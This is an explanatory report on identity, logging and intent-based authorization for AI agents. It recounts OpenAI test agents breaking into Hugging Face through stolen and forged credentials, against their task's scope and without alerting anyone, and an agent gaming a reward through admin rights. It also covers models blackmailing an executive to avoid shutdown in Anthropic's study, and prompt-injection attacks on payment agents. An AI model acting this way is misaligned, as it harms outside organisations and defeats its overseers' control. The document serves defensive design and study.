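The first credential belonged to OpenAI, which gave many of the agents the same login to the package store so they could install software. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the store to give that login administrator access. OpenAI found the damage on 5 July, took the store offline, and removed the shared login from new test runs. Testing resumed on 7 July.

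The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt store. They no longer had the shared login, but the store still answered some requests without any login, and on 9 July it issued anonymous tokens valid for a year. Removing the shared login was sensible, and OpenAI says it helped to close the earlier route to administrator rights, but it did not contain the agents.

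The second group of credentials belonged to strangers who had exposed them by accident. On 9 July, agents found a leaked login for an account at an outside file-hosting service and used the account for storage over the next four days. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. OpenAI counts 14 with permission to upload material, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials. The agent posted what it had found on the message board, which let other agents act as those users.

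The third group belonged to Hugging Face itself. On 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that exploited a weakness in the company's processing system and exposed credentials from a production machine. Those credentials led to others, including logins for cloud accounts and the company's private network, code repositories and internal messaging. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine, the agents had administrative access to several clusters.

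Agents also made credentials. One used signing material taken from Hugging Face to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. As with SPIRE, anyone who holds the signing key can issue credentials that services accept. On 19 July, agents running another internal model on OpenAI's own network found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because the key could produce a valid token for a new account.

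According to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the security tests. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

### What Hugging Face saw, and how long attribution took

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" running on an unknown model. The company's log of more than 17,000 events showed what the attacker did but couldn't show who was responsible, because the attacker used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users and services. Hugging Face says it detected the attack by correlating unusual signals across its security data, with the help of a language model.

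The company revoked the stolen credentials and locked the agents out on 13 July. Some agents noted in their reasoning that their keys had stopped working, and one took the resulting error as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Revocation was probably less effective than it looks, because a large share of the agents had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process shut them down.

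OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests inside the company's network. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in the outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

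Attribution therefore took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's machines, and it depended on stolen credentials turning up in two companies' investigations. A certificate identifying each agent as OpenAI's might not have made it faster, because an agent presents its own credential to services it is supposed to use, and these agents were presenting other people's.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop them. On 27 June, its staff investigated an alert and traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, including the use of the package store as a message board. The on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this alert and other signals as warnings the company missed. In June, at least, OpenAI knew which test the activity came from but misjudged how serious it was.

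### The agents' own identity system

The agents' message board also had an authentication problem, because anyone could post under any name. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response.

Some agents then began to sign their important messages. Each created a key pair and posted the public key next to its name. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys and the board held 429 signed messages. As with a decentralised identifier, no authority confirmed who held each key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

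Wijk and colleagues consider the scheme effective against impersonation. It made cooperation among the agents more dependable, but much of that cooperation was still aimed at cheating on the test. One agent signed a plan asking others to hold off on certain changes, and an agent that checked the signature complied.

### Which measures would have helped

The identity measures that would have made the most difference in this case were on Hugging Face's side.

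| Measure | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the internet through shared services | Prevention | The agents could not have reached Hugging Face |
| Proof of possession for Hugging Face's user tokens | Prevention by this route, delay overall | Leaked tokens would have been useless alone, but agents were also trying to open accounts |
| Narrower rights for each production machine | Containment | Credentials from one machine would not have led to whole clusters |
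| Proof of possession for production credentials | Delay | Agents could not have shared copied tokens, but could still have used the machines they controlled |
| Faster revocation and shorter token lifetimes | A shorter attack | Stolen credentials would have stopped working sooner |
| A separate identity for each OpenAI agent | Faster investigation inside OpenAI | Staff could have traced requests that used it, but not those made with stolen credentials |
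| Certificates, model hashes or secure enclaves for the agents | None | The intended models were running the intended test |

The first row concerns network design rather than identity, and it is the only one that would clearly have prevented the whole attack. Whether the second would have worked depends on how hard it was for an agent to register an account. Hugging Face accepts uploads from its users, so an agent with a new account might have been able to upload the same dataset. Agents did try to open accounts, and in some cases Hugging Face rejected them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

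The Hugging Face intrusion is direct evidence for the third row. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about a production machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got much further with credentials that had broader rights. Least privilege would not have stopped the first intrusion, but it could have limited it to one machine or a few.

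In response to the breach, OpenAI has restricted outbound connections with several independent controls, moved risky code into isolated virtual machines, and removed the package store from its test environment. It is also building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. In its report, OpenAI still calls least privilege and strong authentication vital, but warns against assuming any single control is fully robust. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

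In two other incidents in 2026, agents reached systems outside their task. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Correcting a test's configuration prevents this kind of breach, while revoking credentials can only shorten it. A portal needs to check each visitor's right to open each file. Proof that the visitor was OpenAI's agent would tell the portal's owner whom to call, but it would not protect the files if the portal lacked that check.

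### Misusing access that was properly granted

Some of what the OpenAI agents did involved no stolen credential. In May they built their first message board with the login OpenAI had given them for the package store, and at that stage they exploited no flaw. The store could authenticate the login correctly, but OpenAI had issued it for fetching software, and the agents used it to ask one another for files and answers.

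In another training case, an agent had to publish a post on a local test website and make its "updated" time show a particular date. The website offered no way to set the time, but the agent discovered that its browser was running with full administrative rights and used them to change the record. It did not have to steal these rights, though OpenAI had not meant the task to involve them. The model received a positive reward for the result, and OpenAI warns that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour.

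Least privilege would have helped in both cases. A browser doesn't need administrative rights to publish a post, and a program that installs packages may not need to write anything that other programs can read. Harm is harder to prevent when an agent causes it with a permission its task requires.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether 16 models from several developers would go beyond their assigned tasks. In the best-known experiment, the model managed email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Sending the threat required no new permission, since the model's job was to read and send email. Adding instructions that forbade such conduct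 lowered Claude Opus 4's rate to 37%.

The scenario was artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. The researchers placed the threat and the means of blackmail in a handful of emails, closed off most of the alternatives, and set a deadline, so the model might have treated it as a story with an expected ending. Anthropic said that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. It also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test, though what a model states about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

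The later Hugging Face attack answers part of the objection, because the company's systems were real and nobody designed the test to tempt agents into attacking them. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". The setting was still unusual, because the agents had unsolvable tasks, very large budgets and no cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that an agent's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall to less than 1% of the original rate when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding program of OpenAI's coding product. This result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible for the incident. It suggests that such behaviour depends heavily on how a company sets up the agent, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence about another.

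Few of the agents treated their own doubts as a reason to stop or to tell anyone. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One of them reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task. Agents sometimes restrained one another. One that had gained access to a stranger's email credentials asked on the message board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea, although the credentials would not have stopped it from writing.

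The invoice agent could go beyond its task in either way. Suppose Ana tells it to clear the mailbox by Friday, and one bill matches no purchase order. The agent searches old messages, finds a token that lets a manager approve exceptions, and tries to use it. The token would probably be useless to the agent if it required proof of possession or expired quickly. Identity controls suit this problem well because the agent is trying to use access that nobody gave it.

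Suppose the agent ignores the token and matches the bill to another open order from the same supplier for the same amount. As in the mix-up between the two Northfield companies, the payment passes every check, because the agent is using a permission it needs to pay legitimate bills.

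## What can access logs reveal about what an agent is doing?

When the invoice agent pays against the wrong order, or tries to use a token nobody gave it, the company learns what happened mainly from access logs. An access log is a service's list of the requests it received. An entry usually contains the time, the credential's name, the operation, and whether the service allowed it. How much an investigator can learn from an entry depends largely on the name on the credential.

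### One payment, three log entries

At 8:02 the invoice agent queues a payment of 1,840 euros to the paper supplier. The payment service would write one of these entries, depending on whether the agent used a shared API key, Ana's login, or a delegated token that identifies both Ana and the agent.

```
08:02:11 key=finance-automation queue 1840.00 EUR supplier-0417 PO-2291 allowed

08:02:11 user=ana@example.com queue 1840.00 EUR supplier-0417 PO-2291 allowed

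08:02:11 user=ana@example.com
         actor=spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent/7
         queue 1840.00 EUR supplier-0417 PO-2291 allowed
```

| Question | Shared key | Ana's login | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did a person or a program send the request? | Probably a program | Unclear | A program |
| Which copy of which program? | No | No | Yes, if each copy has its own name |
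| On whose authority? | No | Ana's, whether or not she knew | Ana's |
| What had the agent read? | No | No | No |

The second entry is the most misleading because it looks complete. NIST warns that running agents under a person's login undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. Ana could not prove that the agent made a fraudulent payment, and if she blamed the agent for a payment she made herself, the company could not prove otherwise.

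An agent can also switch from delegation to impersonation partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask its user for more information. NIST points out that an agent could use it to ask for the user's password, and the protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way. If Ana typed in her password, the later log entries would look like the second one.

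Separate names also let an administrator act on what the log shows. If copy 7 misbehaves, the administrator can cut off only that copy, whereas with a shared key they have to stop all ten copies and any other program that uses the key.

### Following a payment from system to system

The Boston bill leaves entries in at least five logs: those of the mailbox, the purchase orders, the login service, the treasury service and the payment service. These entries are hard to match by time when ten copies of the agent are running at the end of the month, because many fall in the same second. The usual remedy is a trace identifier, a random string that the agent's program creates when a task begins and sends with every request. If every service logs the string, a single search finds all the entries for that task.

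In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose adding identity, delegation and permissions to this kind of tracing. They define four types of record, which might look like this for the Boston bill.

| Record | What it captures | For the Boston bill |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What passed between the user and the agent | Ana's instruction to handle the day's invoices |
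| Action | An operation at the point where it took effect | The treasury service reserves an exchange rate |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another | The invoice agent passes `rates.reserve` to the currency agent |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | A token expires, or Ana approves a further permission |

Each record contains the trace identifier and a reference to the event before it, called its parent, if there is one. The sample action record also has separate fields for the actor and the person it acts for. An investigator could start from the rate reservation, follow the parents back to Ana's instruction, and see which permissions were in force at each step.

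Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate the benefit with a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that he cannot cancel. Without linked records, he cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, and therefore whom to ask for a refund.

The design treats the agent as untrusted, so each service records the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. If the currency agent records a quote but the treasury service records a reservation, the mismatch shows an investigator where to look. A service can still omit or falsify records, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not solve this.

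Tracing also discloses information to outsiders. A currency dealer that received the full trail would learn the names of the company's agents and roughly how large the task was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier actors with an opaque identifier at the company's boundary. The dealer then couldn't identify those actors from its own records, so investigators would need the company's help.

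Many outside services could not take part. In reply to the proposal, Sweeney (2026), who is building a tool that delegates credentials to agents, pointed out that consumers' agents work across shops whose only login is a session cookie. These shops have no OAuth server and no delegated token to log. He asked for evidence that attaches to the action itself, whatever login the shop uses.

Even a complete audit trail does not settle who is legally responsible for what an agent did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not who answers for it in law or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified legal person. Responsibility is easier to assign when one company runs the agent and deals directly with the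 person harmed, as in a 2024 Canadian case they cite, in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It is harder to assign when an outside dealer's agent misreads a request from the invoice agent, and each company's log shows its own agent doing what it was permitted to do.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An attacker who controls the payment service, or an agent with too many rights on it, might edit the log. A common protection is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Changing Tuesday's entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company also has to give the latest hash to an outside party periodically.

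Kühlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log for that job, a register that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. It returns a signed receipt for each entry, and every auditor who reads it should see the same history. The company can register a hash of a conversation instead of the conversation itself, so that Ana's messages and the suppliers' details stay private.

A receipt proves that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. If the agent's program falsely recorded that Ana had approved a payment, the transparency log would preserve the false statement. For this reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to keep the records. They also allow agents to keep their own records and exchange them, but acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever operates the agent.

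### The auditing proposals at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz published their first draft in May 2026 and asked the IETF for a session to form a working group. In the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argued that existing logs, tracing systems and authorization protocols each cover part of an agent's activity but share no way to link a user's request to the resulting actions across organisations. The proposed group would have written data formats and protocol extensions, leaving audit policy to others.

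Much of this work depends on other groups. Kühlewind said in a mailing-list exchange with Brooks (2026) that the group would not define new identifiers and would rely on existing efforts instead. Another participant, Thomas Fossati, saw a lot of overlap with the groups that handle workload identity, OAuth, transparency logs and attestation, and called it "both good and bad".

The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, and Kühlewind's published request history includes no reason. The architecture draft continues without a working group. Its second version appeared on 7 September and lapses on 11 March 2027 unless it is renewed.

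A separate proposal from May 2026, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), defines a record for each agent session, a system of audit alerts, and a package of evidence for regulators. It is an individual draft set to expire on 24 November 2026. A company that wants linked records currently has to agree on a format with each partner.

### From a warning to a withdrawal of access

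A log helps during an incident only if someone can act on it in time. The simplest way to withdraw access is to stop renewing it. The invoice agent's payment token lasts five minutes. If the login service refuses to issue another, the agent can't queue more payments after the current token expires, and nobody has to contact the payment service.

Push signals can end access sooner. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard set of messages that services send one another when something about a user, device or session changes. The OpenID Foundation approved the final version in September 2025, after more than six years of work, according to Tulshibagwale (2025) in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* If the company learned at 8:02 that the invoice agent was following a forged message, the agent's access would end as follows.

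1. An administrator ends the agent's session at the login service.
2. The login service sends the payment service a signed "session revoked" message, which identifies the session and can include the time and reason.
3. The payment service checks the signature, finds the session and refuses its requests, although the agent's token has not yet expired.

The last step depends on the payment service, because CAEP messages only describe what happened and the response is set by each recipient's own policy. A service that has not subscribed to the messages will accept the token until 8:05.

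Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event and include "robotic users" in the standard's scope, but most of its details suit human users. The listed credential types include passwords, PINs, certificates and security keys but not API keys or OAuth access tokens, though two services can agree to add types. One event type lets a service report that a subject has moved from low to high risk. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and non-compliant devices but not changes in risk level, so a product could follow it and still ignore a warning about risk.

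An agent can make many calls during even a short delay. In Prakash's test, one handoff between agents took about 2.7 seconds. At three seconds a step, one copy of the invoice agent could make the following number of calls before losing access.

| How access ends | Delay | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate issued a moment ago expires | 60 minutes | 1,200 |
| A payment token issued a moment ago expires | 5 minutes | 100 |
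| A push signal arrives after ten seconds (an assumed figure) | 10 seconds | 3 |

If every call in the middle row queued a payment at Ana's limit, the total would be 500,000 euros. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's sample messages, whose times are only illustrative, the login service issues the notice 168 seconds after the session ends, which is long enough for the agent to make 56 calls. A cap on total daily payments, enforced by the payment service, would stop the agent even without a warning. The company could also send queued payments to the bank only in the evening, which would leave hours to cancel them.

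Noticing the problem usually takes longer than any of these delays. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been on its machines for about two days before the company locked them out. A signal also covers only the credentials that its sender knows about. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody looks after them. For example, ending the invoice agent's session would not cancel a token it had found in an old email.

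### Comparing an agent with its past behaviour

Anomaly detection is one way to notice unusual activity sooner. A monitoring program first builds a baseline of what an identity normally does, such as which services it calls, at what hours, from which machines and how often. It then raises an alert when new activity differs enough from the baseline.

This suits a payroll program well, because the program sends one file to the bank each night and a request to the personnel database at noon would stand out. The invoice agent has no such routine, because a bill without an order number can send it to several other systems. If the monitoring program counts calls to all those systems as normal, an attacker can make them without raising an alert, but if it counts only the usual three calls as normal, every difficult invoice raises one.

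Otsuka and colleagues write that agents have "no stable behavioral anchor", partly because configuration changes alter their behaviour after registration. A new model or an edited instruction could make a month of observations out of date. A copy that runs for twenty seconds also has no history of its own, so the company can build a baseline for everything under `finance/invoice-agent/` and compare each numbered copy with it. If the invoice agent shared a key with other programs, the logs would mix its activity with theirs.

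Some features stay the same however the agent solves a problem. It always runs on the finance machines, it never needs personnel files, and it should not queue more payments than there are open orders. An alert for any break in these patterns would probably catch a thief who used a stolen token from an unfamiliar address. CAEP could help because one of its events lets a service report that it has seen a particular session in use, and the login service can compare these reports.

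Access logs are much less useful for detecting an attacker who changes an agent's goal but keeps the agent within its usual work. Paying a forged invoice involves the same calls, from the same machine and at the same hour, as paying a real one.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful calls are rare. If a company's agents make a million calls a day and 20 are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alerts a day and 18 correct ones.

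```
real alerts   = 20 × 0.90         = 18
false alerts  = 999,980 × 0.001   ≈ 1,000
share real    = 18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%
```

Fewer than one alert in fifty flags a harmful call. Spending five minutes on each alert would take about 85 hours a day, or eleven people working full time. Reducing false alarms would improve these figures far more than catching more harmful calls, which would barely change them.

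| Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector, so a vendor's claim to catch 90% of attacks means little without its false-alarm rate. False alarms also make it risky to revoke access automatically. If a company cut off an agent at every alert in the first row, 98% of those cutoffs would be mistakes.

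Separate identities make an attack much easier to find when it takes many steps. Suppose the million calls come from 50,000 sessions of 20 calls each, every session has its own identity, and all the harmful calls belong to one session. That session would produce about 18 alerts. If false alarms fell at random, about 1,000 other sessions would have one alert each, about nine would have two, and a session with three would appear roughly once every seventeen days. An analyst could ignore every session with fewer than three alerts and still find the attack. In practice the gain would be smaller, because false alarms cluster when one odd invoice causes several unusual calls. With a shared key, the analyst could not group the alerts by session.

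Grouping doesn't help detect the forged invoice, which needs only one harmful call. The small size of Ana's company helps more in that case, because at 120 calls a day the same detector would raise a false alarm about once every eight days. Most alerts would still be false, but Ana has time to review each one, and holding a payment while she checks does little harm.

### How many agents anyone monitors

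Two figures often appear together in writing about agent security: 82% of executives are confident that their policies protect them from unauthorised agent actions, and companies monitor only 47.1% of their agents. Both appear to come from Gravitee's 2026 survey, the source of the figures on shared API keys. Gravitee is a vendor, so it benefits if companies believe they monitor too few of their agents.

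The figures are compatible, since a manager can trust a policy without watching every agent. The 47.1% is probably a rough estimate. To give the right percentage, a respondent needs a complete list of the company's agents, and the Aembit-funded survey suggests that many organisations cannot tell an agent's activity from a person's. "Monitored" could mean that somebody reviews alerts every day or only that a server stores the logs. Even as a rough estimate, the figure suggests that many companies could not reconstruct what some of their agents had done.

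### From what happened to why

With separate identities, linked records and a protected log, the company can establish that copy 7 of the invoice agent, acting for Ana, queued a payment of 1,840 euros to the paper supplier at 8:02. The same entry could result from a genuine bill, a forged one or a mistaken match, so the company needs other evidence to establish the reason for the payment.

Linked records narrow the possibilities but can mislead. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample, an action's parent is the interaction that "motivated" it. If a forged invoice prompted a payment, the parent would be Ana's instruction to handle the day's bills, even though a line in the supplier's email changed the outcome. Ana's recorded words are evidence of her intent, but the link to them shows only that the agent was working on her task. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture does not solve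 the alignment of the model behind the agent.

They also expect records to include cases where an agent should have asked for approval but did not. No program logs a question that the agent never considered asking. An auditor would have to notice that an approval was missing, and would need a rule stating when the agent should have asked.

The inference is much stronger if the company keeps the text that the agent read. If the 8:02 payment went to a new account and the stored email contains an instruction to use that account, injection is the likely explanation. The company could run the model several times on the same text, with and without that instruction, to see whether the payment changes. Storing the text means holding suppliers' bank details and private messages for longer, so the company would need to restrict who can read it.

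Patterns across many log entries can also suggest what an agent is trying to do. If the agent leaves Ana a note about doubtful bills from Monday to Thursday but pays them on Friday afternoons, its goal may be to empty the mailbox by the weekend. But the log would look the same if the unclear bills sent on Fridays happened to come from suppliers whose orders are easy to match, so someone has to read the bills to tell which explanation is right.

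## Can an agent's purpose be written into its credentials and checked?

An access log can show that the invoice agent queued a payment, but the company has to work out the reason afterwards. Several schemes are meant to establish the reason beforehand, either by attaching a statement of purpose to a credential or request or by comparing the agent's next step with such a statement. Their designers often call this authorizing by intent. The schemes differ a good deal in what they check.

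| Scheme | What the check compares | For the invoice agent | Sense of "intent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose field | A label with a list of permitted labels | `supplier_invoice` is on the list | Declared purpose |
| Signed mandate | A purchase with limits that the user signed | Printer paper, at most 600 euros, from two named shops | The user's intent, as far as she wrote it down |
| Approved plan | Each call with steps that the user approved | Read this message, fetch this order, pay this amount | The user's intent for one task |
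| Behavioural contract | The agent's conduct with standing rules | No payment before the agent has fetched an order | Declared purpose, written as rules of conduct |
| Model judge | A call with the task, in a second model's opinion | Does this payment serve Ana's request? | An estimate of the user's intent |

None of them checks the agent's operative goal directly.

### A purpose field

The Open Agent Passport includes a sample refund policy that requires every request to contain an amount, a currency and a reason code. The policy engine refuses the refund if the code is not on a permitted list. For the invoice agent, the list might contain `supplier_invoice` and `credit_note`, so the engine would refuse a payment labelled `gift`.

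Such labels are useful. A personnel database could release bank details only to requests labelled `payroll`, and an auditor could search the log for labels that don't suit the program that used them. But the engine reads the label from the inputs of the tool call, which the model normally writes. A model that has accepted the forged invoice as genuine will label the payment `supplier_invoice`. An agent pursuing some goal of its own could use the same label.

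The company could stop the model from choosing the label. If Ana starts the agent from the accounts portal, the login service could write `accounts_payable` into the token, and no email could change it. Every payment that day would then have the same label, including the fraudulent one. The label would prove which job Ana started, but not that a particular payment belonged to that job.

Uchibeke cites a study by Kiteworks, a data-security vendor, in which only 37% of organisations had purpose binding for agents, meaning controls that tie access to a stated purpose. Even if the vendor's figure is accurate, the benefit of extending these controls to the other organisations depends on who states the purpose.

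### A mandate that the user signs

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that agents could pay for things on people's behalf. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version released in April 2026, defines two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers what it may pay. Each has an open form and a closed form. The open form, as AP2 describes it, captures the user's constraints and goals before the agent has settled on a purchase. The closed form authorizes one specific purchase.

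Suppose Ana is going on leave and asks the invoice agent to buy twenty boxes of printer paper for at most 600 euros. Under AP2, the purchase would go as follows.

1. The agent's program drafts the open mandates. They list the paper, the 600-euro limit and the two shops that the company uses, and they contain the agent's public key.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows Ana the drafts, and she approves them.
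3. The agent finds paper for 580 euros, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent creates the closed mandates, puts a hash of the shop's record in both, and signs them with its own key.
5. The shop compares the purchase with the constraints in the open Checkout Mandate. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, compares the amount and the payee with those in the open Payment Mandate.

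If Ana were at her desk, she would see the exact purchase and approve the closed mandates herself.

AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code to do the checking, even at a shop that otherwise uses a language model. A hijacked agent could not spend 700 euros or pay a third shop. The hash also stops it from using an approval for paper to buy a phone. The limits are better evidence of the user's intent than a purpose field, because a person saw and approved them.

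AP2 forbids the agent to present the open mandates again unless the first attempt was rejected, so that one approval cannot pay for several purchases. This safeguard is weaker than it looks because it relies on the agent to comply. If the agent may be an attacker, the shops and the credential provider must also detect reuse.

The mandates also cover only what somebody put into them. The agent's program works out what Ana wants and drafts the text, and the AP2 specification does not cover how it does this. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined what can go wrong before anyone signs. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own, covering five ways of arranging the system. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one arrangement. An attacker can influence a purchase without forging a mandate, because catalogue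 text, tool results and messages from other agents all shape the purchase before the signature. The researchers' security requirements oblige services to enforce the user's constraints, but the researchers do not assume that those constraints express what the user meant.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured the problem using the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The attacker is a merchant who controls only the text of a product listing.

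| What the listing does | Attacks that succeeded | What their defence, A-VIP, does |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the agent to fetch another user's payment credentials | 90% | Ties each lookup to the session that requested it |
| Leads the agent to fill the cart with something other than what the user saw | 56% | Compares the cart with the displayed listing |
| Makes one factual claim that steers the agent to a dearer product | 73.3% | Asks the user to confirm the spending |

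In its developers' tests, A-VIP stopped the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchase. A structural check can't detect the third, because the more expensive product really is on sale at the listed price. In Ana's case, the listing might claim that the shop is about to discontinue the cheaper paper. The agent would then pay 590 euros instead of 420, and the purchase would still satisfy every constraint. Ana meant something like "the cheapest paper that works in our printer", and the 600-euro limit only approximated that.

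The constraints can also be missing. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates with no constraints, and that AP2's software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. The sample for purchases with the user absent includes a list of payees and a range of amounts. A developer who starts from the first sample and later lets the agent buy unattended would have to add such limits.

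### A plan approved before the work starts

Under plan approval, a person agrees to a list of steps, and ordinary code checks each of the agent's calls against it. NIST mentions such approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. For the paper supplier's bill, Ana might approve three steps: read the supplier's message, fetch order PO-2291, and queue 1,840 euros to `supplier-0417`. If the message contained an instruction to send the supplier list to a stranger and the agent followed it, the call would match no step and fail.

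A plan covers the means as well as the end, which matters when different routes to one goal have different side effects. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that can prepare a report from company records either on the company's own machines or through a hosted service. The second route also gives the records to another firm. A user who approved only the goal would not have chosen between the two routes.

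The invoice agent has to get the order number and the amount from the email. If Ana approves a plan before the agent opens the email, the plan has to leave those details blank, as in "pay the order that the bill matches", and the email's contents then determine them. If she approves it afterwards, an attacker's text may already have shaped the plan, and the protection depends on Ana noticing.

An approval can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message an agent has already queued. Suppose the agent queues a payment on Monday and Ana disputes the delivery on Tuesday. The payment still matches the plan she approved, so the payment service has to check for disputes again before sending the money.

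### A behavioural contract

A behavioural contract is a set of rules that apply to an agent in every task. Otsuka and colleagues describe a version called Agent Behavioral Contracts, in which an authority attaches the rules to the agent's identity when issuing it. A program enforces them during each run, and a violation triggers a correction or a shutdown. The invoice agent's contract might require it to fetch a purchase order before each payment, forbid two payments against one order, and stop it after sixty payments in a day.

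A contract's rules can refer to earlier steps, so they can forbid a sequence of calls even if each call is acceptable alone. Nobody has to know the order numbers in advance, so a contract doesn't have the blanks that weaken a plan. If the rules were attached to the agent's identity, outsiders such as the company's bank could also see which rules the agent is supposed to follow and refuse agents without any.

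The bank would still need evidence that something enforces the company's rules. Uchibeke describes *Proof-of-Guardrail*, which uses a secure enclave to produce a cryptographic proof that a particular check ran. With both the declaration and this proof, the bank could establish that the company had declared certain rules and that a genuine program was applying them.

Otsuka and colleagues object that an agent can follow every rule in its contract and still pursue a misaligned goal, because the enforcing program checks the agent's conduct but not the reasoning behind it.

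### A second model as the judge

A company can also use another language model to check whether each call makes sense. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, which checks whether a proposed action contributes to the user's task. This allows for needs that nobody wrote down. If a bill has no order number, the model can accept a search through old messages as a reasonable next step, while a fixed plan would block it.

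Zhou and Zhang add that relevance to a task is not the same as authority. If the invoice agent found a manager's token in an old message, using it to approve an exception would help clear the mailbox, so a judge that checked only relevance to the task might allow it. The judge therefore has to supplement ordinary permissions, not replace them.

How well a judge works depends on what it reads. A judge that sees only Ana's request and the proposed call cannot recognise the forged invoice, because paying a supplier 1,840 euros fits her request. A judge that also reads the email might notice the sudden change of bank, but the attacker can then include text aimed at the judge as well as the agent.

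The available evidence on adversarial text comes from models that made the decision themselves, without a separate judge. At the easiest level of Uchibeke's banking contest, where the model's own judgement was the main barrier, the model declined to request a transfer in only about a quarter of attempts. A judge kept out of the conversation might do better, because participants could not argue with it directly.

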